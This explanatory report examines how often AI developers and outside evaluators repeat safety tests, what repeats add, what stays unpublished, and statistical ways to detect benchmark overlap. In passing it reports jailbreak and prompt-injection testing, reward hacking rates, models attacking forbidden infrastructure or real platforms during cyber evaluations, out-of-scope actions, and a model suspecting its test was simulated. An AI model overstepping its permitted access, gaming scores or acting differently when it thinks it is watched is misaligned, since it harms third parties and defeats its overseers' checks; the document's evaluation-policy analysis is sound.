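# Repeated AI safety evaluations across developers: how common they are, what they add, and how to avoid needless duplication

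## What counts as repeating a safety evaluation

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something harmful, or whether its safeguards hold. In the simplest kind, the tester sends the model requests for things such as dangerous instructions or abusive content, and checks whether it refuses, offers something safer or helps. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes this method and red-teaming, in which people try to trick a model past its safeguards. An input that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak. In more elaborate evaluations, the tester also gives the model tools and a task, such as breaking into a simulated computer network.

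Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Anyone who has the items can run them on many models. A harness is the software that gives the items to a model and scores its answers. Testers differ in elicitation, the effort they put into getting a model to show the most it can do or the worst it will do. Two teams using the same items can get different scores because one allowed more attempts or supplied better tools.

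Developers do much of this testing themselves and publish part of it in a system card, a document released with a model that reports its tests and safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests leading systems before and after release, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Its American counterpart, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Independent organisations such as METR run tests too. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available models for abilities that could speed up AI research. Academics contribute mostly by building and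 criticising benchmarks. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 of them.

An evaluation is first-party if the model's own developer runs it and third-party if anyone else does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) separately classifies contractors as second parties, arguing that independence requires freedom from commercial ties to the developer. Some firms act as both second and third parties. Gray Swan (2026), a security company, conducts private evaluations for AI developers and also runs public ones at its own expense.

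### One model, five testers

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Most of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) covers OpenAI's own tests, which included difficult conversations drawn from real use, a fixed set of jailbreaks, automated attackers that adapted over several turns, and tasks in which a permission check blocked the model halfway through. For most of these tests, the card compares Astra's score with that of a predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

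Outside organizations also tested Astra. Gray Swan measured its resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file turn an AI agent against its user. Across 1,810 attacks, Astra's estimated attack success rate (here, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts gets through) was 8.5%, against 27.0% for Sol. Irregular, another security company, tested hacking ability. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. OpenAI's card also has sections on alignment evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator.

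Many of these tests repeated earlier ones, though in different senses. Here, a repeat is any evaluation that addresses the same question as an earlier one, whether or not it is worth running. Repeats fall into four kinds, which differ in cost and in what they add.

| Kind of repeat | What is new | What someone pays for again |
|---|---|---|
| Same test, same model, another party | A second reading of a model that someone has already measured | Compute, and the time of any experts who take part or grade; the items and harness too, if the first party keeps them private |
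| Same test, successor model | Data on a new model | Compute and expert time, often including a fresh run of the old model |
| Same test, another developer's model | Data on a new model, and a comparison between developers | Compute and expert time, plus work to fit the harness to another company's system |
| Different test of the same property | A second angle on the property, if the tests really differ | Writing and reviewing the items, usually the harness, and compute |

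### The same test again

When another party re-runs a test on the same model, it checks only whether the first result was right. That can matter a good deal, but it depends on the developer's cooperation, at least before release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's safety policy at 25% on third-party replication because the policy promised work with outside testers only where the developer thought it warranted, and contained no explicit commitment to have any evaluation replicated. Developers can also stop giving access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' latest models, which for Anthropic would be the second refusal within a month. Two parties can also avoid repeating a test by running it together, as the British and American institutes did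 in their joint pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's o1, which AISI announced in December 2024.

Repeating an evaluation usually means running the same test on a successor model, and the results can be hard to predict. Irregular ran three suites on both Astra and Sol. The average success rate rose from 27% to 59% on multi-stage attack scenarios, but only from 51% to 52% on a set of evasion tasks. Both suites measure offensive hacking ability, yet the change on the first would have been a poor guide to the change on the second.

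A successor can also get worse, and repeating an evaluation can prompt the developer to adjust it. In November, OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for high-risk requests after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks decline, according to system card passages reproduced in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger thezvi.

The effort needed for such a repeat varies widely. An automated benchmark takes compute and someone to check the output, while an exercise with human experts requires bringing experts back. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, specialists worked with the model on biological and rare-earth scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing their submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes these figures from Anthropic's card. Each scenario had 16 participants,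 and the time limit appears to have been 16 hours. If every participant used the full time, the two scenarios took 512 hours of specialist time before any grading, and repeating the exercise for the next model will take a similar amount.

OpenAI warns that scores in its older cards are generally not comparable with those in its new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change. A fair comparison therefore requires running the old model again under current conditions. Tests with the same name may also differ. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published in October, has sections called "Respecting Warnings" and "Broken Search Tool", as does the Astra card, but OpenAI had updated some of its alignment evaluations between the two cards.

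Running the same test on another developer's model gives information that no company can get by testing only its own systems. When AISI ran its cyber evaluations on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, that model became the second to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations. AISI concluded that recent gains in hacking ability were not confined to one model family, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Results can also differ widely between developers. Gray Swan tested models for reward hacking, which means exploiting gaps in a scoring system to get a high mark without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

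### A different test of the same property

The remaining kind of repetition, building a new test for a risk that existing tests already cover, is the most expensive and the hardest to judge. One example is DualChem, a chemical misuse benchmark that the company Scale AI built with CAISSI. Experts curated 600 new questions, evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them, and Scale ran about 30 models on them. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale justifies the benchmark by saying that older ones concentrate on openly harmful requests, while DualChem covers realistic questions whose answers could serve good or bad ends. Scale also reports that models often answered questions even when they had recognised them as potentially dual-use. This is Scale's account of its own product, but if it is accurate, DualChem covers the same topic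 as earlier tests with different content.

The Astra card contains a smaller example. In OpenAI's internal test of indirect prompt injection, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. A failure rate of 0.21% per query would compound to about 3% over 15 independent tries, yet Gray Swan measured 8.5%. The comparison is rough because the attempts are not really independent and the scenarios differ. Still, both tests show that Astra improved, but they give different impressions of how much weakness is left. One plausible reason is that OpenAI trains its models against the same sort of automated attacker it uses in the internal test, while Gray Swan takes its attacks from contests among outside red-teamers.

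A shared label is therefore poor evidence of duplication. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks assigned the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a similar result for three benchmarks of AI agent safety. Across the same 18 models, the median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

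### Repeat, replication, redundancy

People who complain of duplicated testing tend to confuse replications with redundant evaluations, which deserve opposite treatment. A replication is a repeat run to check whether an earlier result holds. A redundant evaluation is a repeat whose result would not change anyone's beliefs or decisions enough to justify the resources it takes.

A replication can reveal errors in published scores or make those scores more credible. OpenAI published Astra's scores on HealthBench, a public test of how models answer health questions, on 3 September and revised them on 22 September to correct for a misconfiguration. During the nineteen days when the official scores were wrong, an outside team with access to the model could have run the same public items, and a mismatch would have been a reason to look for the fault. Matching scores would have been less informative,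 but a score that two separate set-ups produce is less likely to result from a quirk in either one.

Rerunning the two older prompt-injection tests that OpenAI dropped from the Astra card, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", would have been redundant. Recent models had saturated them, scoring so near the top that the tests no longer separated one model from another, and another run would almost certainly have produced a similar score. Irregular did a plain repeat when it put Astra through challenges that Sol had already faced. This was not a replication, because Irregular was not checking Sol's result, and it was not redundant, because Irregular learned a great deal.

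The categories can overlap, since a tenth replication of a result that nobody doubts is also redundant. Whether a test is redundant depends on what people already know. A test from which OpenAI's staff would learn nothing may be the only evidence available to a regulator who has never seen the company's internal figures.

### Old benchmarks and near-copies

Most of the cost of a benchmark comes before the first score, from writing the items, having experts review them, and building and debugging the harness. Testing another model adds only the cost of running it and produces a new measurement, so running an old benchmark on a new model is rarely redundant. The main exception is a saturated benchmark, where scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish between models.

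A near-copy, by contrast, adds little for its cost. Suppose another team wrote 600 more dual-use chemistry questions in DualChem's style, ran the same 30 models on them, and found the same ranking and about the same scores. The two evaluations together would cost 2F + 2nc, and the second would only make the first's estimates somewhat more precise. That gain would have cost less if the original team had added more items or another team had replicated the evaluation with the original items.

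There are decent arguments for near-copies. One concerns contamination, the presence of test items or answers in a model's training data, which makes its score misleading. Once a benchmark has leaked, a fresh set of similar items may be the only way to get an accurate score, and Scale's head of policy gave this as a reason for governments to hold their own tests. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends some deliberate overlap within a set of tests as "mutual verification". Any single test carries hidden assumptions about how a model will approach a problem, so a capable model may fail it and a weak one may pass by luck. This second argument supports running a few similar tests with different assumptions, but gives much weaker support to a copy that keeps the assumptions and changes the wording.

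### Three questions before the next test

Gekker and colleagues advise anyone designing an evaluation to begin with the decision it will inform, such as whether to release a model. The same approach helps people decide whether to build, fund or require an evaluation. They need to know whether anyone has already run the test, whether running it would add anything, and whether the parties could share a test or a result instead of each paying for their own.

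Public documents often don't show whether a test already exists. Gray Swan says that much of the leading developers' evaluation data remains private, and the Associated Press reports that CAISSI has stopped publishing its research. Finding no record of a test is therefore weak evidence that nobody has run it.

The value of a further test depends on whose decision it could change and how likely it is to change it. The technical term is "value of information", which means the expected improvement in a decision from learning a test's result before deciding. It can be high for an exact replication and close to zero for a new benchmark.

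Some parts of an evaluation are easier to share than others. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents in one of its tests acted against real people. Before most evaluation resumed, several teams worked on tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a reassessment of how the institute designs its tests. Other organisations that test dangerous hacking skills need similar protections, and AISI described its changes in the hope of helping them. Test questions are harder to share than scores, because a benchmark like DualChem is useful only while models have not seen its questions.

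## What developers report running, and what stays unpublished

Repetition is easiest to see when several developers report scores on the same public benchmark. Desai and colleagues compared 56 benchmarks and checked which of them developers had reported for 11 commercial model releases from April 2025 to March 2026.

| Benchmark | Subject | Releases reporting it | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU or a variant | General knowledge | 8 | OpenAI (3), Anthropic (2), Google DeepMind (2), DeepSeek (1) |
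| BBQ accuracy | Social bias | 3 | Anthropic (2), OpenAI (1) |
| WMDP | Knowledge that could help someone make weapons | 1 | xAI |
| Model-written sycophancy test | Telling users what they want to hear | 1 | xAI |

For the other two releases, xAI's Grok 4.20 Beta and Alibaba's Qwen3, the developers reported none of the 56.

MMLU appears in eight of the 11 releases, but developers use this general knowledge test to show how capable a model is, not how safe it is. BBQ, a set of questions about ambiguous social situations, is the only safety benchmark here that two developers report. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on BBQ match rankings on reasoning tests more closely than those on other bias tests. Fifty-two of the 56 benchmarks appear in none of the releases. They include HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two public tests of whether models refuse harmful requests.

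These counts cover only the 56 benchmarks in the study. The researchers left out benchmarks with private items, benchmarks that needed human graders and tasks that took more than one exchange with the model. These rules exclude most of the tests a developer would use to find out whether a model could help with a biological attack or break into a company's network. The counts can therefore miss a lot. The row for the Grok 4.20 beta is empty, yet xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published seven weeks after the beta's release, has sections on cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.

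### Tests that two developers share

The developers' own documents give a fuller picture. The next table starts from OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's cards for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and for Claude Sonnet 5, and xAI's cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6, and it uses older releases to fill some of the gaps. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

| Area | Named by two developers | Named by one developer | In-house tests |
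|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | VCT, LAB-Bench (Anthropic, xAI) | WMDP, Biosecurity VCT, BioUseBench (xAI) | Anthropic's trial of help with acquiring bioweapons, and its expert red-teaming |
| Cyber | ExploitBench, ExploitGym (Anthropic, OpenAI) | OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 (Anthropic); CyberGym, CVE-Bench, SecureCodeReview, HackerBench (xAI) | Anthropic's internal suite |
| Autonomy and AI research | None | RelBench (xAI) | SpaceXAI MTS Eval (xAI); OpenAI's tests of whether a model respects restrictions |
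| Refusal | None | None | Separate sets at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI |
| Bias | BBQ (Anthropic, OpenAI) | None | Anthropic's prompts on bias and integrity |

Five of the 15 named tests appear in two developers' documents, though not always in the same year. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a company-by-company comparison by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists the VCT (a virology test that includes images) and part of LAB-Bench among Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, released in 2025. xAI used both for Grok 4.6, released in 2026. The overlap in cyber tests is more recent. Anthropic reports results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym for Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

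Google DeepMind and Meta hardly appear in the table, but they don't necessarily test less. Google organises its reporting by type of risk. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers CBRN, cybersecurity, machine learning research and harmful manipulation, with an exploratory approach to misalignment. Readers have to search several documents to find the individual tests. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a comparison on a personal website, notes that Google splits its account of Gemini 3 Pro between a model card, a safety report and a methodology supplement. The comparison groups Meta's release of Muse Spark with newer releases that give thresholds, scorecards and external evaluations. A scorecard can show that Meta considered a risk, but not whether its test items resemble those of other developers.

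Published descriptions vary widely in detail. In the November 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's comparison, one cyber entry covers eight challenges that test reconnaissance, tool development, tool use and operational security, along with the test environment and performance baselines. Another entry lists the kinds of attack the developer considered and mentions threat modelling exercises. An outside team could judge from the first description whether its own planned test would overlap, but the second is too vague for that.

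Evaluations that share a name can also overlap less than the name suggests. ExploitGym is an academic benchmark in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text (a flag). OpenAI took some of the benchmark's hardest problems and planted a second flag in the surrounding test infrastructure, which the model had no permission to attack, to see whether a model that kept failing would cheat. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden infrastructure in 55.4% of cases. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of cases. Astra's 42.4% and 1.3% are both "ExploitGym" results, but they come from different sets of problems, and OpenAI designed the second test to measure honesty under pressure rather than hacking skill.

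### The same tests on successive models

Repetition within a company is much easier to document. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reuses the refusal test from the Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast cards. In that test, a separate model grades the answers to an internal set of requests that violate xAI's safety policy. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* includes two cyber benchmarks, CyberGym and HackerBench. xAI kept both for Grok 4.6 and added CVE-Bench and SecureCodeReview.

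Google seems to work the same way. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the evaluation approach and the safety policies. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists 16 cards for Gemini models dated between 19 February and 5 November 2026. Several of these are for image or audio models, which need partly different tests, and some of the dates may be for updates. Even so, if Google runs a text-safety test on every suitable release, it would have run that test many times in under nine months.

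Because the tests already exist and the models are new, this safety testing probably involves little waste, except where the tests are saturated.

### Many benchmarks, few standards

Far more safety benchmarks exist than developers report using. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 released between 2018 and 2026, close to the 210 that Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed. It labels only seven "Popular", which requires clear status as a community standard or strong citation figures. The number of new benchmarks peaked at 57 in 2023, about four times as many as the year before, then fell by 18% in 2024 and more steeply in 2025.

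Solanke also counted 137 stale repositories on GitHub, where researchers usually publish a benchmark's code, and 96 stale datasets on Hugging Face. These counts may overstate abandonment, because a benchmark of fixed questions can remain usable for years without changes to its files. But one that depends on current software or a particular grading model may break soon after its maintainers stop updating it. For someone deciding whether to build a new benchmark, the counts are mainly a reason to check whether an old one still runs, since repairing it could take much less work than writing and reviewing new items.

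The catalogue describes the field as fragmented rather than short of benchmarks. Solanke looked at how each benchmark calculates its scores and found that the same label often covers different measurements. A "safety score", for example, can mean that a model leaked no forbidden information, that it met a set of equally weighted personal safety criteria, or that it did well on a weighted scale of medical safety. Conversely, some benchmarks report several scores that come from nearly the same procedure, which makes the evidence look more varied than it is.

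Fragmentation is a plausible reading, but the catalogue is the work of one author, who describes the argument about conflicting scores as qualitative and says a systematic count would strengthen it. More importantly for duplication, a count of 195 benchmarks can't show how often anyone repeats a test. Researchers may spend money building a benchmark, run it a few times for the paper that introduces it, and never use it again.

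### How much goes unreported

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, measured public reporting on a larger scale. They examined seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of people who prepare data or moderate content. They scored 186 reports that developers issued when releasing a model and 248 sources that appeared after release, and they interviewed developers about their choices. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties and 17 entirely from developers. In the remaining 20, a developer reported results for its own model and other companies' models.

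They found that developers' reporting was sparse, often superficial, and declining for bias and environmental impact. Third parties covered bias, harmful content and performance gaps more broadly and rigorously. Some of that difference probably comes from how the team chose its sources. Third-party papers generally had to be peer-reviewed, which removes a lot of thin work, while the developers' sources included blog posts and press releases. The decline in developers' bias reporting doesn't depend on that comparison. If developers still run their old bias tests but have stopped publishing the results, outside researchers could be repeating work without knowing it.

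Reuel and colleagues excluded joint evaluations with AISI, METR and Apollo Research because those concentrate on areas such as biosecurity, so their study doesn't measure how much developers leave unpublished about the most dangerous capabilities. Some developers publish a good deal in those areas. In a July 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute counted more than ten biology and chemistry evaluations for Claude Opus 4 but none for DeepSeek's R1.

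Developers publish less about the safety of AI agents, which can use software and take actions for their users. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, drawing on public information and correspondence with their developers. The developers of 25 agents disclose no internal safety results, and the researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23. The index has eight safety-related fields for each agent, and 135 of the 240 entries had no public information. The gaps were largest for agents that businesses use to automate their work.

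Staufer and colleagues use "none" for confirmed absence and "none found" when they found nothing public, so "none found" is little evidence of what a company has done in private. They also recorded information about each agent rather than the model it runs on, and nearly all of the agents run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. A business product with no published safety tests may therefore rely on a model that its developer and several outside teams have tested. Those tests don't establish how the finished agent behaves, since its tools, memory and permissions can change what it does. Only four of the 30 agents have their own system cards.

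Partial disclosure is common too. The AI Agent Index's entry on Gemini notes that Google described only the general direction of change in its usage-policy tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave no absolute numbers. This shows that Google ran such tests, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know whether an independent run would give the same result.

### Why developers keep results private

Some test content is dangerous to publish. A detailed account of a model's best answers on a weapons task could help someone build the weapon, and a description of a successful jailbreak could help people use it before the developer fixes it. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 card links to a redacted version of the company's August 2026 risk report, which is one way to release the conclusions without the sensitive details.

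Contamination is a reason for developers to withhold test items, but a poor reason to withhold scores. xAI, for example, keeps its refusal questions private and still reports results from them.

Withholding the test questions does not protect a developer's reputation, because a bad score is embarrassing without them. The problem is greatest for developers who write hard tests. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the resulting error rates do not represent ordinary use. A journalist or competitor could easily quote the figures without that warning. A company that ran an equally hard test and published nothing would avoid the problem.

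Publishing also takes work, which continues after release. OpenAI's change log for the Astra card has six entries dated between 9 and 29 September 2026, including corrected scores, clarifications of the alignment tests and appendices on related products. The developers whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed gave low priority to social impact disclosures that didn't help the company sell a product or comply with a rule.

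Legal exposure may also keep some results unpublished. Reuel and colleagues suggest that developers have been slow to adopt some forms of documentation because they fear revealing unlawful use of training data. Publishing a safety result carries a comparable risk, because if the model later contributes to harm, the result could show that the company knew about the weakness. How often lawyers block publication for this reason is unknown.

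A developer that withholds details because of hazardous content or contamination can still announce that a test exists and give a general result. One worried about embarrassment, cost or lawsuits has reason to say nothing. An outsider should therefore be quicker to suspect an unpublished result when a developer is silent about bias testing than when it is silent about virology testing, because a developer could mention a virology result without revealing anything dangerous.

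### Estimating whether someone has already run a test

The useful quantity for someone planning an evaluation is q, the probability that an unpublished test has already answered the same question about the same model. They rarely need to know the rate of duplication across the whole field.

An estimate needs two inputs. The first, p, is the probability that somebody would have run such a test, judged before searching for it. The second, d, is the probability that a test of this kind would leave a public trace if somebody had run it. If a search finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives:

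q = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The numerator is the chance that somebody ran the test and left no trace. The denominator is the chance of finding no trace, whether or not anybody ran it.

| p, before the search | q if 30% of such tests leave a trace | q if 90% leave a trace |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 2% |
| 60% | 51% | 13% |
| 90% | 86% | 47% |

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured d for safety evaluations. The table shows that a failed search is good evidence that a test is new when developers publish most tests of that type, but barely changes the estimate when they publish few.

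A developer's safety framework, the policy that sets out which risks it will assess and how, is a good place to start when estimating p. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has capability levels for CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation and machine learning research, and a separate one for stealth and situational awareness. An outsider can reasonably assume that Google tests its leading models in all of these areas. Occasionally a framework names a benchmark. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) mentions WMDP, which the company had used for Grok 4.1 and used again for Grok 4.5 and 4.6. xAI will probably run WMDP on the next Grok model too, so an outside run might still be worth doing as a replication but would be hard to justify as a way to fill a gap.

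The wording of a system card can reveal unpublished tests. Google introduces the safety results for Gemini 3.1 Pro as "some of the internal safety evaluations" it conducted, which implies there were others. Anthropic says in its Claude Sonnet 5 card that it reports four cyber evaluations "in more depth". OpenAI mentions regression tests that check whether Astra resists jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. A team that wants to try old OpenAI jailbreaks on a new OpenAI model should therefore put q close to 1, at least for the jailbreaks OpenAI knows about.

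Timing affects d, because a model often reaches the public before its documents do. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had published no model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although a spokesperson said the model had gone through internal development and assurance evaluations before release. Google's list now includes a card for it. In July, Nolan (2025) reported that xAI had released Grok 4 without a card while claiming to have evaluated it internally. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August. In both cases, a researcher who searched in the first weeks would have found almost nothing. Waiting a month or two can save a researcher from running a test that the developer is about to report.

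When a developer stops reporting a test, it is harder to judge whether the developer still runs it. OpenAI reported BBQ accuracy for GPT-5 in August 2025, but Desai and colleagues did not find it in the releases of GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4. OpenAI may have stopped running the test, or it may still run it but no longer consider the score worth publishing. Since the company already has a working version and the test is cheap to run, a q of about one half seems reasonable for those two models. Someone who knows OpenAI's habits better could defend quite a different figure.

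Public incidents raise p because they give several teams the same idea at once. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI then built its ExploitGym test with the forbidden second flag. Cases in which models had attacked the software supply chain of real open-source projects prompted AISI to write its own test of whether a model would leave the scope of a hard hacking task. In the simulation, internet access appeared to be available by accident, and the model could try to insert malicious code into a project it had no permission to change.

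The two tests gave different impressions of Astra. It made no attempt on OpenAI's planted flags, but AISI recorded out-of-scope behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often raised the possibility in its reasoning that AISI's environment was simulated, so it might behave differently in a real one. AISI's test still added important information. A planner who had put q near 1 and dropped the idea because OpenAI was obviously working on the problem would have made a mistake, since the probability that somebody has asked a question is only a proxy for the probability that they have answered it.

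Evaluators' own statements are usually the clearest evidence of what was tested, since they name the model and describe the work. According to the Astra card, AISI also ran an older, already documented set of tests in which the model assists with safety research at a simulated AI company. Apollo Research used six environments to look for deception and sabotage during three days of testing. From this, another group could learn that a similar test of Astra exists and how short it was. Three days is little time to look for rare behaviour, and Apollo thinks low rates of misbehaviour in its results provide little evidence either way.

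The last option is to ask the developer, though many may not answer. Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to correct the entries on their agents. Twenty-three per cent responded in some form, and only four of the 30 agents received substantive comments. A question about private safety tests might get fewer answers, since it asks for new information. Suppose that q is 51% and that a developer who has run the test would say so 13% of the time, roughly the rate of substantive comments. Even if a developer who hadn't run it would never reply, silence would lower q only to about 48%. A short email is still worth sending because a positive answer could make the test unnecessary, but a lack of reply should hardly affect the decision.

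If five developers each had a 30% chance of having privately built a certain kind of test, and their choices were independent, the chance that at least one had built it would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The true figure would be lower, because developers read the same research and respond to the same incidents, so their choices aren't independent. This calculation is more relevant to someone who wants to build a new benchmark, and could ask to borrow an existing one, than to someone who wants a result for one particular model, because few organisations will have had early access to that model.

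### The rate of duplication

Nobody can calculate a duplication rate for safety evaluations from public documents. The rate would be the number of repeats divided by the number of evaluations, and developers publish an unknown share of both. That share also varies by subject, so scaling up from the published tests would give a misleading estimate.

At least five named tests in biology, cyber and bias have appeared in two developers' public documents. In all five cases, the same test was run on different companies' models. Developers also routinely run their old tests on new models. Most of the repetition that outsiders can see is therefore of these two less wasteful kinds.

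The more expensive kind of repetition, in which several teams each build a test for the same property, happens mostly out of public view. Refusal is the best example, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all test whether their models refuse harmful requests, each with its own private test set. This is certainly repetition, but whether it wastes money depends on how much the test items overlap. If the four sets are near-copies, one shared set would have been enough, but if they differ because the companies' policies differ, perhaps all four were needed. Policy probably explains at least some of the difference, since OpenAI and xAI each grade answers against their own safety policy.

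Anywhere from zero to 75% of that construction work could therefore be avoidable, and the published scores don't narrow the range. To narrow it, someone would have to read at least two of the private sets and compare them.

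## Telling whether two evaluations measure the same thing

An outsider who can't read the questions in two evaluations can instead compare how models score on each. If both tests measure the same property, models that do well on one should usually do well on the other. Benchmark builders often don't explain why their test measures what it is meant to. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found that only about half came with such a justification.

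### Comparing two rankings

The check starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. The analyst ranks the models on each test and calculates how closely the rankings agree, usually with Spearman's correlation, ρ:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings give about 0, and opposite rankings give −1. (The formula assumes that no models tie.) Suppose five models take two refusal tests and get these invented scores:

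| Model | Test X | Rank on X | Test Y | Rank on Y | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 1 | 70 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 85 | 2 | 74 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 78 | 3 | 61 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 64 | 4 | 40 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 51 | 5 | 45 | 4 | 1 |

The last column adds up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Every model scored lower on Test Y, but this doesn't affect ρ, because a harder test can lower every score without changing the ranks.

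For comparison, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, note that scores on the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at about 0.82. They treat anything below 0.40 as low. By that standard 0.8 is high, but five models are far too few to rely on. Five models can be ordered in 120 ways, and eight of those orders would give a correlation of 0.8 or more with Test X, so two unrelated tests would look at least this similar about 7% of the time.

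### Predicting one test from several

A new test may not closely match any existing test and still add little, because several old tests together predict its results. The usual measure of this is R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

For each model, y is the score on the new test and ŷ is the score a regression predicts from the old tests; ȳ is the average of y across models. An R² of 0.9 means the old tests account for 90% of the variation between models' scores on the new test, which leaves 10% for new information and noise. The analyst should predict each model's score from a regression fitted without that model. Otherwise, a regression with many old tests and few models will fit chance patterns in the data, and R² will be too high.

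Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026) work through the whole procedure in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*. Their benchmarks test how well models understand objects and spaces, as robots must, and none tests safety. The method can still be applied to safety evaluations because it needs only scores for an overlapping set of models. They collected 405 scores for 51 models on 12 benchmarks, mostly from published documents, and ran another 159 evaluations to fill gaps.

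The average correlation between pairs of the twelve benchmarks was 0.49, but two pairs were close substitutes. EmbSpatial and CV-Bench, which both test a model on things like position and depth in a single image, correlated at 0.88. Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench, which both require a model to point to a location, correlated at 0.86. Predicting each benchmark from the other eleven gave R² values from 0.32 to 0.73. ERQA, a test of reasoning about a robot's surroundings, had an R² of 0.71 although it belonged to neither pair, so pairwise comparisons alone would have understated its overlap with the other benchmarks.

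Overlap also distorts average scores, since a model gets credit twice for a skill that two benchmarks measure. When Navasardyan and Davtyan merged each pair of substitutes into one score, 22 of the 51 models moved at least three places in the overall ranking, including GPT-4o, which rose nine.

They then looked for a smaller set of benchmarks, adding one at a time according to this rule:

U = g × (1 − R²)

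The spread of a benchmark's scores is g, and R² measures how well the benchmarks already chosen predict those scores. Four benchmarks gave 78.5% of the total for all 12. Where2Place had the second-widest spread, but the procedure passed over it three times because RefSpatial-Bench, which was already in the set, helped predict its scores.

The later steps of this selection are less reliable because they use only 27 or 28 models and hold none out. When the procedure reached ERQA, the ten benchmarks already chosen appeared to explain 95% of the variation in ERQA scores, compared with 71% in the held-out analysis. Much of that difference is probably due to overfitting.

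The rule would also need changing before anyone used it on safety tests. A test for a rare, catastrophic behaviour might give nearly every model the same score, so g would be close to zero, but the test would still be very useful if it identified the one model that failed.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

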